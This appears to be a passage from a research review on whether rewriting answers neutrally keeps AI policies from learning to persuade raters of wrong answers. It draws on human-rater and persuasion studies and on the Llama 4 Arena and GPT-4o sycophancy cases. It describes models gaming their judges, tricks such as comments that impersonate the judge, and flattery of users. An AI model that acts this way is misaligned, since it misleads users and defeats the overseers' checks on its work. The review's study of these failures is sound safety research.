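### Reading the results

The same final FPR can mean different things depending on how it changed across checkpoints and what happened to right answers. The table gives hypothetical excess rises, in percentage points, at an early, a middle and a final checkpoint.

| Outcome | Raw rating | Neutralized rating | Approval of right answers under neutralized rating |
|---|---|---|---|
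| Durable | 5, 12, 20 | 0, 1, 1 | Same as under raw rating |
| Delayed failure | 5, 12, 20 | 0, 2, 15 | Same |
| Failure | 5, 12, 20 | 5, 11, 19 | Same |
| Raters merely reject more | 5, 12, 20 | 3, 7, 12 | 29 points lower |

A durable protocol keeps the excess rise close to zero at every checkpoint, while the rise under raw rating confirms that the training was strong enough to persuade people. To test for durability, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and call the protocol durable only if the whole 95% interval for its excess rise lies below the margin. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small study would produce one for almost any protocol. If the true excess rise is zero, this test needs about 1,500 wrong answers per cell for 80% power, or 2,900 with the correction for raters. Showing that a protocol is durable takes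 about four times as many ratings as detecting a 10-point failure.

Even then, the result holds only up to the KL divergence that the policy reached, because the protocol might have failed if training had continued. A protocol that fails late can still be useful to a developer who stops training early and keeps measuring, though the safe amount of training may differ for another policy.

The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. In this row, each answer makes an impression on the rater, the impressions follow a bell curve, and raters approve answers above some threshold. Training improves the impression wrong answers make by the same amount under both protocols. The only difference is that raters of neutralized answers have a threshold one standard deviation higher. They approve 61% of right answers instead of 90%, and the final excess rise shrinks from 20 points to 12. The protocol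 removed none of the persuasion, but an experimenter looking only at the excess rise would conclude that it had removed 40%.

Rewriting can produce this kind of strictness. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 genuine entertainment stories in the style of hard news and asked models whether they were fake. GPT-5.2 called 22% of the originals fake and 32% of the rewrites. Rewriting corrected 2 of its 11 mistakes and caused 7 new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10% fake in both versions, because three corrections offset three new mistakes. Human raters may react differently, but neutral prose could plausibly make them more suspicious of everything, or less interested.

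The confidence ratings from step 1 let an experimenter separate strictness from resistance to persuasion. As Wang did for model judges, the experimenter can use answers outside the main comparison to set each protocol's threshold so that 80% of the starting policy's right answers pass, then keep that threshold fixed. With only five confidence levels, the two protocols' pass rates may not match exactly, so the experimenter can instead compare AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If AUC falls as much under neutralized rating as under raw rating, neutralizing hasn't made people harder to fool.

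Some results would not show whether the protocol works. If the excess rise under raw rating is also near zero, there was no persuasion for the protocol to prevent. This happened with Zhou's model judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the policy was already right 89% of the time and training didn't inflate approval. A flat FPR is also uninformative if training on neutralized feedback never raised the policy's reward. The experimenter would then need harder questions or longer training before drawing a conclusion about the protocol.

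## How far the results carry over to human raters and larger models

Until someone runs such a test, developers have to judge neutralizing protocols from experiments that differ from real training. Most used model judges, policies with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, short answers that a program could check, and raters that never changed. In many, the judge's verdict was the reward, whereas companies usually train against a reward model fitted to people's ratings. Each difference can make raters look easier or harder to fool than they would be in practice, and can also change how much a neutralizing protocol seems to help, not always in the same direction.

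### People who take the model's word

The stronger model judges in the school mathematics experiments could solve most of the problems themselves, but people who rate a capable model's work often can't solve the problems it was given. They therefore have to decide what to do with answers they don't understand.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with a language model, and the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*, a paper presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew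 the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can make a pair more accurate than either member alone, even if the person never checks the model's arguments.

The pattern is only suggestive, because hard questions would produce longer conversations and more mistakes under almost any strategy. It also didn't appear on QuALITY, where a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole story, which means few of them could have known the answer on their own.

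Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with human raters. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of the participants also saw a short argument for each option. This half was right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone, while the other half was right 69% of the time.

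The main experiment gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

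On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so the result may depend on those questions. Still, participants had 20 minutes, far more than the three that Wen and colleagues allowed, and they did no better than if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers.

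Someone who defers in this way approves every wrong answer to a question they can't answer, even when the answer is rewritten in a plain style. A neutralizing protocol could therefore show almost no residual persuasion while its raters approved most wrong answers throughout.

Experiments with capable model judges probably understate how many wrong answers people would approve before any training. They may overstate how much the FPR then rises, partly because people who already approve most wrong answers can't approve many more. People would also see through some of the tricks that worked on models, such as the comments impersonating the judge in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

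Presentation may matter more to people than to models. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's Qwen judge and most of Wang's judges were shorter than average, while Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. If that difference holds generally, a neutralizing protocol has more bias to remove with human raters than the model results suggest.

### Arguments for and against an answer

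Some protocols add material to an answer instead of removing its style. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how different explanations affect people who can follow a problem but probably can't solve it. They assigned 125 high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

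| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

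The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the two-sided explanation produced the lowest false positive rate. The full reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did. Even the one-sided argument did better than no explanation, because it raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

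The differences in FPR are also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations has a standard error of about 7 points, and more if some participants were more lenient than others.

Static tests like these can show that a protocol is already failing and what people do when they can't check an answer, but not whether the protocol will still resist persuasion as models are optimized harder. A policy rewarded for approval under the two-sided format could learn to write weak objections to its own answers. In this study a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both sides, and keeping such a model out of training would reduce that risk.

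### Models selected to persuade people

The largest experiments that optimized models against people measured political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with language models about 707 political issues. In one part, they trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 12 replies gives a KL divergence of 1.57 nats per turn, or about 11 nats over an average conversation of seven turns.

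| Models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models, with selection by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Open Llama models, trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Selection by the reward model raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, so some persuasion learned from a reward model does carry over to people. Wen and colleagues also found this, though critics consider their setup unrealistic. But a reward model makes mistakes that people don't, so some optimization produces replies that only the reward model favours. Experiments that count how often the training judge is fooled will therefore overstate how often people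 are.

A reward model can also partly reverse the effect of a neutralizing protocol by learning to reward length or confidence even though the raters didn't. Experiments in which the protocol's own judge supplies the reward don't train a separate reward model, so they probably make protocols look more durable than they would be in a company's training.

The strongest predictor of a model's persuasive effect was the number of checkable claims it made. Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones, but it isn't clear that false claims caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That's a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If the number of claims is what persuades people, rewriting answers in a uniform style won't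 help much, because a faithful rewrite keeps every claim.

A limit on length might do more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models were instructed to argue using information but had no special training. They shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, and in a separate experiment they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

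The models' replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the models to about 51 words and made them take about as long to reply as a person. Those models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Of the two, only length is relevant to a rater who reads a finished answer.

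These effects are shifts in opinion, not FPRs. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the effect is the average shift compared with a control group. Someone who moves from 40 to 49 may still oppose the policy, and may have moved for good reasons. An FPR instead measures how often raters judge a wrong answer to be correct, and these policy statements have no correct answer. The 2026 study does include one measure with a threshold, the share of people who had opposed a stance but supported it after the conversation. That share was 48% for those who talked with a model and 24 to 34% for those who talked with the various groups of human persuaders, but these participants weren't asked to look for errors either.

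### Would larger policies do better by being right?

A policy can earn a higher rating by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing, and a very small policy has little room to improve its accuracy. Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points of accuracy even when it was rewarded for correctness. A more capable policy may find it easier to produce a right answer than a convincing wrong one. If so, the small-model experiments overstate how much larger models would learn to persuade raters of wrong answers.

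Several results support this argument. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the side with the right answer gained more as the debaters got stronger. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired reading experiment, which used a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for their prior positions on subjective questions than against them. The paper presents this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

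However, that last result offers no protection against sincere mistakes, because when a model favours a wrong answer, the same effect would make the error more persuasive.

How far the results carry over depends largely on which quantity a developer cares about. Suppose a rater answers when they know and defers when they don't. These invented figures show 100 answers from a starting policy and 100 from a larger policy that learned the task well.

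| | Starting policy | Larger policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, on questions the rater can answer | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 8 |
| FPR | 50% | 80% |

The FPR rises by 30 points, but the rater approves fewer than half as many wrong answers. If the number of errors falls to a quarter, the FPR would have to more than quadruple for wrong approvals to increase, which is impossible if it starts above 25%. So where a larger policy can learn the task, the small-model experiments probably exaggerate the total number of errors that raters approve. They don't exaggerate how hard the remaining errors are to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that model judges had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors, which suggests that the small-model experiments understate this difficulty.

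Larger models aren't automatically more accurate, either. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that when post-training was held constant, ten times more training computation made models 1.83 points more persuasive, and larger models' claims were also more accurate. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness, and in one experiment more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about as many as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Using the reward model to select replies also made the commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive, about a quarter of its effect on the open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves less to select from. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that other kinds of training can still change such a model's persuasiveness substantially.

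Tests with small policies may overstate how well neutralizing protocols in particular work, because small policies rely more on length, as Rafailov and colleagues found. A larger policy might instead use selective evidence or subtle reasoning errors.

### Work without a short answer

Zhou's limit on wrong approvals under commit-first judging depends on tasks having exact answers. Most professional work, such as writing an essay, a legal memo or a treatment plan, has no exact answer, so experiments on school mathematics probably overstate how durable commit-first judging would be for such work.

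Long answers also contain many claims, and a rater may not have time to check them all. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. A rater with three minutes would have about eight seconds per claim. A single overall verdict is also less informative when an answer is partly right. For open-ended work, it would be better to ask raters about individual claims and compute the FPR over the false ones.

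The mathematics results may, however, understate the benefit of neutralizing. Tone, structure and apparent thoroughness have more influence on tasks where nobody can check an answer by comparing two numbers. Raw ratings would probably fail faster on such tasks, and a neutralizing protocol could prevent more of the damage than it does in mathematics, even if it leaves a higher FPR.

### Raters who learn

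If a judge never changes, the policy can keep exploiting the same mistake until training ends. But companies can collect new ratings on the trained policy's answers, rewrite their instructions or retrain their raters. Experiments with frozen raters are therefore probably too pessimistic about rating processes that are maintained. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept more of its quality when they added penalties during training, which supports this.

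Experience alone may not help people, however. Raters who see a policy improve have good reason to trust it more, but they then also trust its remaining errors more. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, even research didn't reduce people's confidence in wrong answers. Expert feedback on the specific errors raters missed would be more useful than practice alone. None of the human studies above followed raters through repeated rounds of such feedback, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Each change also creates a new protocol, so an FPR measured under the old protocol no longer applies.

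### Two cases from practice

Companies have also optimized models for the approval of ordinary users. The public cases have no control group or gold labels, so they're much weaker evidence than an experiment, but they involve human raters and large models.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. It took second place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, later said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that Willison also quotes that tuning a version to rank near the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released version had no such tuning.

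The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth with Arena's correction for length and formatting. The released version, entered a few days later, ranked 32nd without the correction. The three-place drop and the thirty-place gap between versions are not enough to tell how much of the gain from tuning the correction removed. The two versions may have differed in more than style, small differences in score separate many ranks, and a fair comparison would also need the released version's corrected rank.

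Meta had probably tuned the model for ordinary votes, in which case this was also a static test of the correction. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) reports that the experimental Maverick fell in the rankings when Arena widened the correction that month to cover emoji and emotional tone. A maintained protocol might work this way in practice, with each new correction added after someone notices the feature it covers.

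In the second case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later because the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

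In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial used the fully trained model, so it wasn't a static test. It failed because it had no independent gold label; it measured the same kind of user approval that training had rewarded.

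The case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy, since OpenAI changed several things at once. Sycophancy also differs from winning approval for wrong answers, and OpenAI didn't publish error counts from before and after the update.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o outlasted the episode. Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having reversed an earlier removal after complaints. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) describes a model that many users loved despite its sycophancy and the harms linked to some conversations. The removal isn't a second test of user ratings, because it was a retirement rather than a failed update.

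Other companies' models show the same tendency. In 2026 Anthropic reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic describes these two subjects as exceptions. Neither has an answer key, so experiments with exact-match labels offer little guidance about them.
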